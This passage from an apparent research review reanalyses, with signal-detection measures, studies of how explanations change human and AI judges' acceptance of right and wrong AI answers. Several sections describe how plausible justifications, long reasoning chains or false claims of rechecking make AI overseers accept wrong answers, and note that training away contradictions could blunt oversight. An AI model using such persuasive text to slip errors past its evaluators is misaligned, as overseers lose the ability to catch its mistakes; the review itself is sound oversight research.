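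| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

People without AI experience who read text explanations followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Experienced people who read the same kind of text distinguished right advice from wrong about as well as the study's average participant. When shown bar charts, experienced people switched to wrong advice more often than to right advice.

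These rates describe subgroups. Spillner and colleagues tested how readily people switched overall, but not whether explanations changed the two rates by different amounts. Among people without AI experience, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). For experienced people, the study's estimates imply a ratio of about 1.8. The study is therefore better evidence that text explanations lowered inexperienced people's criterion for switching than that they changed anyone's ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones.

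Even the comparison of switching rates is flawed, because the researchers tested texts and bar charts in a second round with a different AI system. They had limited this system to the same accuracy as the first, but the two systems' mistakes may have differed in how convincing they were.

Many participants also barely read the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Participants had little reason to read on at that point, because the AI had just agreed with their first choice. But in 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Some of the effect may have come from the mere presence of a paragraph. The researchers could have tested this with an uninformative control text.

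### A reanalysis of sixteen conditions

Berger and colleagues used the standard signal-detection model to look for a general pattern. Four of their ten data sets included conditions with explanations: the beer reviews, the book reviews, a skin-cancer study with dermatologists, and Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Together these gave 16 conditions, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. They found no clear overall pattern in either d' or c, although explanations might be expected to raise d' and lower c.

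Berger and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, because they had to infer most of the rates at which people adopted advice that contradicted their own view. In the skin-cancer study they could observe this directly, since the same clinicians judged each lesion with and without the AI. In the other 15 conditions, people saw the AI's output before giving any answer, so the researchers compared them with a control group that had worked alone. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI's verdict on a case, but only 30% of the people who saw its output did, the estimated acceptance rate was 25%, because disagreement was a quarter lower.

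An estimate like this is very noisy for a single case, because each hotel review had only about five judgments per condition. If two of the five people in the control group disagreed with the AI, the estimate for that review could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Berger and colleagues' rules for two special cases bias their estimates. They set the acceptance rate to zero when people who saw the AI's output agreed with it less than the control group did. Chance increases then stay in the average while chance decreases count as zero, which pushes the estimates up. They also set the rate to zero when the whole control group already agreed with the AI, which pushes the estimates down. The whole control group probably agreed with the AI more often when it was right, so this second rule may lower H more than F and make discrimination look worse than it was.

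In 11 of the 16 conditions, people saw both the AI's verdict and a genuine explanation. In three of the hotel-review conditions, they saw highlights, a heatmap or examples without the verdict. A fourth condition, judging by its name, showed the verdict and the AI's accuracy with no explanation, and a fifth used a heatmap with random highlighting.

The skin-cancer study avoids the problem of inferred rates, but it tested the conditions in a fixed order. Its 116 clinicians judged the same lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. They were no more accurate with explanations than with the diagnosis alone, though many may have settled on an answer before seeing the explanation.

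The reanalysis is reasonable evidence against explanations having a large benefit in every task. It doesn't rule out that they improved evaluators' judgment in some conditions and worsened it in others.

### When people accept too little

In the ten data sets, people without explanations usually accepted too little advice, adopting only 34% of correct opposing advice, as the previous section described. Still, compared with people working alone, those who saw advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because there were two possible answers, their agreement with the AI rose by nearly the same amount on right and wrong advice.

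Confidence explains some of the resistance. In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, on visual puzzles, people adopted a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Both findings fit the concern that two-step designs anchor people to their first answer.

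Whether explanations should be designed to raise acceptance of the AI's answers depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone barely beat guessing. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the AI's advice would have matched or beaten their tiebreak procedure. For the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Evaluators' criterion for accepting answers was already close to neutral there, so an explanation could help much only by improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

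### An experiment in which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with questions from the US law school admission test is the strongest case for explanations among these studies. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5's predictions, of which six were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the predictions. The other three groups of 20 also saw, respectively, the model's explanations, an expert's explanations, or the model's probability for each option.

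| What participants saw | Right predictions accepted (H) | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given the model's explanations accepted 27 percentage points more of the right predictions and corrected 20 points more of the wrong ones. They were the only group to score above 60%, which a person would have scored by accepting every prediction.

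The middle column gives only an upper limit on F, because the questions had more than two options and people could reject a wrong prediction but still choose another wrong answer. People with the model's explanations corrected 47.5% of the wrong predictions, so they accepted at most 52.5%. With H = 89.2%, their d' was at least 1.17. The prediction-only group, with H = 62.5%, would need an F of about 20% to reach a d' of 1.17. Since this group corrected 27.5% of the wrong predictions, it would have had to choose a different wrong option more than half the time. That is hard to believe of people who accepted most of the right predictions, so discrimination almost certainly improved in this sample.

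The sample is small, however. Each group gave 80 verdicts on wrong predictions, all about the same four mistakes. The 95% interval for the 20-point gain in corrections runs from about 5 to 35 points before allowing for clustering. If the explanations for two of the mistakes happened to contain an obvious slip, the result might not hold for other questions. The paper also prints identical test statistics for the differences in corrections and in accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

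The model's explanations may have helped because they put the argument in words, which a reader can compare with the question. This is harder with visual puzzles. In the first puzzle experiment, explanations appeared after the prediction and changed very few answers. When the prediction was right, the percentages that Cohen and colleagues report correspond to 70 right answers out of 108 before the explanation and 67 after it. When the prediction was wrong, they correspond to 33 out of 98 both times. A test of whether explanations affected answers differently for right and wrong predictions gave an odds ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.86, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible.

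In the second puzzle experiment, people accepted 84.2% of the right predictions when shown written explanations and 75.8% when shown probabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant. Together with the lower rate of corrections described in the section on study design, this looks like people accepting predictions whether or not they were right, though the comparison still mixes predictions from two models.

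The paper's claims have become more cautious. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and stated that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The August 2026 revision dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere. The new conclusion fits the data better. But Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the quality of the explanations together, so they can't tell which change made explanations useful for logic questions.

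The displayed probabilities also differed between the two tasks. For the puzzles, the model often spread its probability over several options, which could warn people that its answer was doubtful. For the logic questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw these probabilities accepted right predictions 7.5 percentage points less often and corrected wrong ones 7.5 points more often. Greater suspicion would produce this pattern, although a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

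### Contradictions and cheaper checks

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. However, people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that such contradictions might help evaluators catch errors.

The finding about contradictions concerns F, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. Whether contradictions help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones also depends on how often they appear in explanations of right answers. Suppose evaluators accept 70% of answers with a consistent explanation and 30% of those with a contradictory one. If 30% of the explanations for wrong answers contain a contradiction, F falls from 70% to 58%. If only 5% of the explanations for right answers do, H, the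 share of right answers accepted, falls to 68%, and evaluators can tell the two apart somewhat better. If contradictions are equally common in both, H also falls to 58%, and evaluators accept fewer answers without getting better at telling them apart.

Evaluators use contradictions in an explanation as a clue that the answer is wrong. Training a model to write explanations with fewer contradictions, without making its answers more accurate, would take away that clue and could make oversight harder.

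Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and that many explanations fail because reading them is about as much work as solving the task. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

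There is good reason to expect H not to fall in this case, because a check that exposes a wrong answer should also confirm a right one. People who check more should therefore reject few right answers, and might accept some they would otherwise have rejected. But over-reliance measures only the acceptance of wrong answers, so without the matching figures for right answers, the result could also mean that people became more suspicious of every answer. The logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' study fit the idea of easy checking, and H rose on them.

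### Experiments that leave the question open

Wen, Zhong and colleagues' 2024 study of models trained on human approval reported how often people accepted wrong answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance rose by 23.5 percentage points. Each question had two possible answers, so the wrong answer was the same before and after training and only the argument for it changed. This comparison of F for two styles of argument is sound, but judging discrimination also requires H.

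Overall approval rose 9.4 points while correctness changed little, which allows a rough estimate of the change in H. If 60% of the model's answers were right, the rise in F alone would add 0.4 × 23.5 = 9.4 points to overall approval, so H would not have changed. If half were right, H would have fallen by about 5 points. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the reported bugs in the training setup limit what can be concluded from them.

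Recchia and colleagues tested 106 non-experts working with an untrusted model. The participants answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a probability for each option, read an answer written by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions the model had written to help them check its answer.

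After doing research, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence because a non-expert would probably miss a contradiction. Confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But people answered only 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, and they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model.

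The extra research questions did not help. People who received them gained as much confidence in wrong answers as the others did, but less confidence in right answers. The difference was modest and came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests they were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the accuracy scores of 73% and 74% do not show. For the items the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

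This experiment can't show what an explanation adds, because both groups read the model's written answer. A third group that saw only the model's choice would have made that comparison possible. The probabilities people gave suit an ROC analysis, since each one is a graded rating of the same answer.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 participants answered two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read the model's arguments for each option. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The article tests each group against the model but not against the other group. It also gives only pooled accuracy, so people who read both arguments may have spotted more errors or may just have agreed with the model more often.

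The least complete evidence comes from a field experiment on explanations in professional screening, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Boussioux said in an interview in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat* that the explanations significantly increased people's tendency to follow the recommendations.

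A later version of the study compared evaluators' decisions with those of four independent experts. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary from August 2026, reports that evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale, and 54% of the time when they worked alone. Recommendations without a rationale brought decisions closer to the experts', but adding a rationale removed that improvement. The rationale had its strongest effect when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators then advanced fewer proposals that the experts would reject (false positives) and rejected substantially more that the experts would advance (false negatives).

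These terms describe errors about proposals, so they need converting before they can be applied to verdicts on the AI. The conversion is simple when the AI recommends rejection.

| Evaluator's decision | Experts would reject (AI is right) | Experts would advance (AI is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the proposal | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice, a false negative |
| Advances the proposal | Rejects right advice, a false positive | Rejects wrong advice |

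Here, fewer false positives mean a higher H, and more false negatives mean a higher F. With a rationale, evaluators followed the model's rejections more often, whether or not the experts agreed with those rejections. The summary gives no rates, so we can't tell whether discrimination also changed.

Even a rise in both rates has more than one possible explanation here. If evaluators followed more recommendations to reject while their overall agreement stayed near 75%, they probably followed slightly fewer recommendations to advance. They may have become harsher on the proposals without trusting the model more. A reader would need H and F separately for each type of recommendation, with and without the rationale, to find out which happened.

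## What studies of AI judges found

Two 2026 studies of AI judges found criterion shifts in opposite directions. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made the judges more lenient, while Chen and colleagues found that detailed accounts of the checking an assistant claimed to have done made them stricter.

### Explanations of answers about images

Cai and colleagues showed each of 14 AI judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, but not the reference answer. The images were medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. The judges ranged from small open models to proprietary ones such as GPT-5.4. Only the text beside each answer varied. The table gives averages over the judges.

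| Text beside the answer | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning borrowed from another item | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain justifications lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for correct ones. The 95% interval for the change in c, which measures bias towards accepting or rejecting, runs from −0.50 to −0.29, so the shift towards acceptance is clear. The interval for the change in d', which measures how well the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Without explanations, d' was about 0.5, so the judges could have lost almost a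 third of their discrimination or gained about half. Pooled accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation.

The presence of an explanation alone can't account for the leniency, because the empty text made judges very slightly stricter. The borrowed reasoning made them much stricter but barely changed d', so the irrelevant text made them more likely to reject both correct and wrong answers.

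Explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when given a plausible explanation. It accepted 10% when given the empty text, which roughly measures how often verdicts change for other reasons.

The effect of explanations varied widely between models. With explanations, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 points for the eight open-source judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with plausible explanations as with empty text, so the content of the plausible explanations had little effect on it.

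GPT-5.6 Luna is the most interesting exception. With plain justifications, it accepted more correct answers (83% against 77%) and fewer wrong ones (61% against 72%). No rising ROC curve passes through both points, so its discrimination improved in this sample. Its d' rose by 0.50, from a very low 0.17. But empty text raised its d' by 0.29, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the content of the justifications. Treating its verdicts as independent gives an interval of about ±0.57 for the gain. The true interval is probably narrower because both conditions used the same answers, but Luna's gain was also the largest of 14 judges, so some of it is likely to be luck.

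Cai and colleagues then tested 12 of the judges on 240 answers about objects in everyday scenes. With plain justifications, the judges accepted an average of 42.5% of wrong answers, up from 27%. Luna's d' rose again, by about 0.24, but this time its criterion also fell by about 0.25, so it accepted slightly more wrong answers. An explanation can therefore improve a judge's discrimination and make it more lenient at the same time.

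### Instructions that tell judges to be careful

Cai and colleagues tried to correct the leniency of ten of the judges by adding a sentence to their instructions. The table shows results for answers accompanied by the original reasoning, with d' and c computed from the average rates.

| Condition | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 77.5% | 59.8% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no extra instruction | 90.2% | 75.9% | 0.59 | −1.00 |
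| Be conservative in accepting | 86.3% | 69.2% | 0.59 | −0.80 |
| Work out your own answer first | 88.8% | 73.2% | 0.60 | −0.92 |
| The explanation may bias you | 89.1% | 75.7% | 0.54 | −0.96 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 89.5% | 77.2% | 0.51 | −1.00 |

Telling judges to be conservative worked best, but it undid less than half of the shift. It did not change d', as we should expect from an instruction about strictness. Having judges work out an answer first barely improved discrimination on average, even though it gave them something to compare.

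The instructions affected individual judges differently. The conservative instruction cut Gemma 3 12B's acceptance of wrong answers from 73% to 50%, which was lower than when it saw no explanation, but also cut its acceptance of correct answers from 93% to 77%. The same instruction had no noticeable effect on InternVL3.5-8B. When Gemma 3 27B had to answer the question first, it accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. A developer would have to test each instruction on the judge that will use it, with both correct and wrong answers.

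The judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so they may have had little chance to check the text. In a separate test of six open-source judges, reasoning step by step before giving a verdict helped a little. Plain justifications raised their average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale when they reasoned first, compared with 14.1 when they answered directly.

### Accounts of checking that make auditors stricter

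Chen and colleagues asked five models to oversee an assistant that recommends restaurants. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements for the recommendation. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service at a budget price. The flawed recommendation was over budget, and the evidence included a reviewer's complaint about an $80 meal for two. Every task displayed a similar review.

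The recommendation came with no account of how the assistant had chosen it, a short four-step account, or a detailed account that went through each requirement and said it was met. A fourth version also claimed that the assistant had rechecked one specific requirement. For flawed recommendations, this was the requirement they broke, so the claim was false. The researchers wrote these accounts from templates, so they don't record what any model did.

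Chen and colleagues count rejecting flawed work as a hit, whereas a hit in the table means accepting correct work. H in the table is therefore 1 minus their false-alarm rate, F is 1 minus their hit rate, and c has the opposite sign from theirs.

| Account shown | H | F | Pooled accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Concise | 50% | about 1% | 0.75 | 2.25 | +1.12 |
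| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 0.70 | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of re-checking | 40% | 0% | 0.70 | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error in all four conditions. But they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they saw no explanation and 60% when they saw a detailed one.

These figures come from the half of the experiment in which the reviews did not name the restaurant. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections in that half, the overseer said it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. This complaint disappeared in the other half, where the reviews included the names. Acceptance of correct work was also higher there, but it still fell as the accounts became more detailed.

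| Overseer | H, reviews without names (no account → fullest) | H, reviews with names (no account → fullest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42% → 4% | 75% → 35% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47% → 25% | 74% → 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% → 42% | 95% → 70% |

In many of the remaining wrongful rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. A list of declared checks may lead an overseer to look for proof of each one and reject the work when it finds none.

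Two Claude Opus models changed less. When the reviews had no names, acceptance of correct work fell from 78% to 70% for one model and from 74% to 63% for the other. Chen and colleagues call both models flat, but the intervals for the models' trends without names are wide enough to include an effect as large as Gemma's. When the reviews had names, one of the two models showed no trend.

### What detection near 100% can tell us about sensitivity

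Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the criterion and left sensitivity intact. The pooled d' values fit this, but they depend on very few verdicts. In the first of the two tables, each condition has about 285 verdicts on flawed work. The overseers missed four errors without an account and none with a detailed one. Since z is infinite at 0%, the d' of 2.66 for detailed accounts could be calculated only with a correction for extreme rates. If the true miss rate with a detailed account were 1%, which zero misses in 285 cannot rule out, d' would have fallen to about 2.1.

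The criteria that Chen and colleagues report imply that one overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected all 57 flawed recommendations both with no account and with the fullest one. Yet applying their formula to its rates gives a d' of about 2.2 with no account and 0.7 with the fullest. For another overseer, Gemma 3 27B, d' rises from about 1.9 to 2.2, because it had made three of the four misses that occurred when there was no account.

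Neither change tells us much about discrimination. Once F is zero, it can't fall further as an overseer becomes stricter, so every loss in H looks like a loss of d'. Discrimination would really fall if detailed accounts made correct work look less well supported while flawed work looked as bad as before, but the verdicts would be the same, so the experiment can't distinguish this from a stricter criterion.

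The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the accounts did not stop overseers from noticing plainly visible errors. In 98% of the rejections of flawed work, the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and this share hardly varied with the account. To test sensitivity itself, a researcher would need errors that overseers miss fairly often. The overseers also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, so a researcher could draw ROC curves from the existing data to help test sensitivity.

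Chen and colleagues use the confidence ratings to examine whether low confidence could flag wrongful rejections. It might for Gemma, whose confidence averaged 76 when it rejected correct work and 91 when it accepted correct work. Qwen3-Next-80B was about equally confident in both cases (94.4 and 94.9).

### What the stricter criterion costs

Chen and colleagues also calculate how the shift would affect an organisation that audits 1,000 pieces of work, half of them flawed. Without an account, the overseers miss 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 pieces of correct work. With a detailed account, they miss none and wrongly reject 300, so the total number of mistakes rises from 202 to 300. The detailed account prevents 7 missed errors but adds 105 wrongful rejections, so it is better only if a missed error is more than 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

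The break-even ratio of 15 assumes an even split between correct and flawed work. If 90% of the work were correct and the overseers' rates stayed the same, the ratio would be 135. The ratio also depends on the same four misses. The 95% interval for a rate of 4 in 285 runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%, so the ratio could be from about 6 to 55, even if the detailed account does eliminate misses.

### Long chains of reasoning

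Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found shifts in both directions in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then showed each answer to AI judges with and without the reasoning behind it. A judge had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Counting "certain" as acceptance sets a stricter standard than asking whether an answer is more likely right than wrong.

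Tu and colleagues define one error measure as a share of the wrong answers and the other as a share of the correct answers, but they report both as shares of all answers. Dividing the first by the share of answers that were wrong gives F, and dividing the second by the share that were correct gives 1 − H. The table shows the results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Arrows show the change when the judge could see the reasoning.

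| Judge | Author of answer and reasoning | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 2.50 → 0.68 | −0.30 → −1.48 |
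| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.59 → 0.42 | −0.10 → −0.55 |

When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the small judge became far more lenient, while the two strong judges, DeepSeek and Claude, became stricter. Pooled accuracy rose from 63% to 76% for DeepSeek and from 76% to 84% for Claude. Tu and colleagues read such gains as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but d' did not rise for either judge. Only 23% of these answers were correct, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more answers. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were correct, leniency inflated accuracy in the same way, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95%.

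DeepSeek's reasoning clearly harmed the AI judges' evaluations. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, which cannot result from moving along a single ROC curve. GPT-4o went from accepting about one wrong answer in six to accepting seven in eight. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer.

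Reasoning can also help a judge. On a balanced set of 140 answers to harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 80% of correct answers and 74% of wrong ones without reasoning, and 97% and 70% with it. It was the only one of six judges to improve on both, so the result needs repeating.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18% when the facts came at the start of the reasoning, and to 39% when they came at the end. The paper reports only acceptance of right and wrong answers together here, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's ability to distinguish them changed. But the drop resembles how Cai and colleagues' judges responded to borrowed reasoning, and suggests that judges treat irrelevant text as a reason to doubt the answer.

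Other recent studies answer only part of the question. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong solutions. That share depends on how many solutions were wrong, so it isn't a false-acceptance rate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measures both kinds of error, but the explanations in it are the reviewer's own. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three newer judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. Those ratings poorly predicted which explanations would get a request approved, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.56 to 0.62. The judges did better when asked directly whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed,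 with areas of 0.67 to 0.97, so the choice of question can evidently matter as much as the material a judge is given.

### Why the criterion moved in opposite directions

The two main studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Cai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An image that the judge must interpret | Written reviews, including one that exposes the error |
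| Wrong answers accepted without an explanation | 58% | 1.4% |
| Added text | Reasons why the answer fits the image | Checks that the assistant claims to have made |
| Judge's instructions | Say whether the answer is correct | Act as an independent reviewer and verify claims |
| Change in c | −0.39 (plain justification) | +0.65 (detailed account) |

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B's criterion moved in opposite directions in the two studies. It fell by 0.39 with plain justifications of answers about images and rose by 0.68 with the fullest account of restaurant checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's criterion also moved in both directions in the study by Tu and colleagues, depending on which model had written the answers and reasoning. The size of the shift still differs between models, and it was small for the Opus models and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

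Visible evidence probably limits leniency. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 judges blank images, plain justifications lowered the criterion by about 0.61, compared with 0.48 when the same judges saw the real images (both figures are calculated from average rates). In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges scored better on a combined measure of precision and detection when they could see the source that a text was based on. But better evidence did not reverse the shift toward leniency in Cai and colleagues' study. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, explanations rewritten to be persuasive raised acceptance of wrong answers from 16% to 23%.

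The type of text is a more promising explanation. Cai and colleagues' justifications described what was supposedly in the image, which gives a judge a reason to believe the answer. The accounts in Chen and colleagues' study mostly reported that checks had succeeded, without quoting a review. In that respect they resemble Cai and colleagues' empty text, which mentioned careful examination and cross-referencing. That text also made judges stricter, though only by 0.08. But the accounts named each requirement, which gave the overseer specific claims to doubt.

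Instructions may have contributed too. Chen and colleagues told their overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against the evidence. An overseer given those instructions may read a list of claimed checks as a list of things to test. Instructions alone seem unlikely to account for the whole difference, because in Cai and colleagues' study the instruction to be conservative moved the criterion by only about 0.2. However, *Represented but misread* shows how easily wording can move a criterion. The average absolute shift in c was 0.78 from changing the order of the answer options and 0.42 from including a sentence about the base rate. The shift of 0.39 from plain justifications is smaller than either.

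Nobody has yet varied these factors within one experiment. A researcher could take one set of answers, some with easily seen errors and some with hidden ones, and show each with either a justification that cites evidence or an account of checks. The instructions could be neutral or encourage suspicion. Hidden errors matter most, because people worry most about being fooled by them and Chen and colleagues did not test whether an account of checks can lead an overseer to miss them.

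### Why the results may not hold for people

None of the three main studies had people judge the same answers as the models. Chen and colleagues say that their comparison with human over-reliance is only conceptual, and the people in Cai and colleagues' study rated the quality of the questions and texts but did not act as judges. Directly comparing the sizes of the shifts in people and models would therefore confuse differences between the evaluators with differences between their tasks.

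An AI judge processes the whole explanation every time, while people often skip it, as many participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues did. A flaw in the middle of a long explanation might therefore affect an AI judge's verdict but go unnoticed by a person. People can also become more or less trusting over a series of trials, but an AI judge that is given one answer per call can't.

AI judges may share blind spots with the model they are judging. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers in Cai and colleagues' main test and was also one of the judges. When shown no explanation, it accepted 82% of its own wrong answers, more than any other judge. A person looking at the same chart or scan will often make different mistakes and could catch some errors the model misses.

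People may still be misled by the same texts, and for similar reasons. But a developer who plans to use human evaluators has to measure those evaluators' H and F directly, since even two AI studies that included the same model found shifts in different directions.
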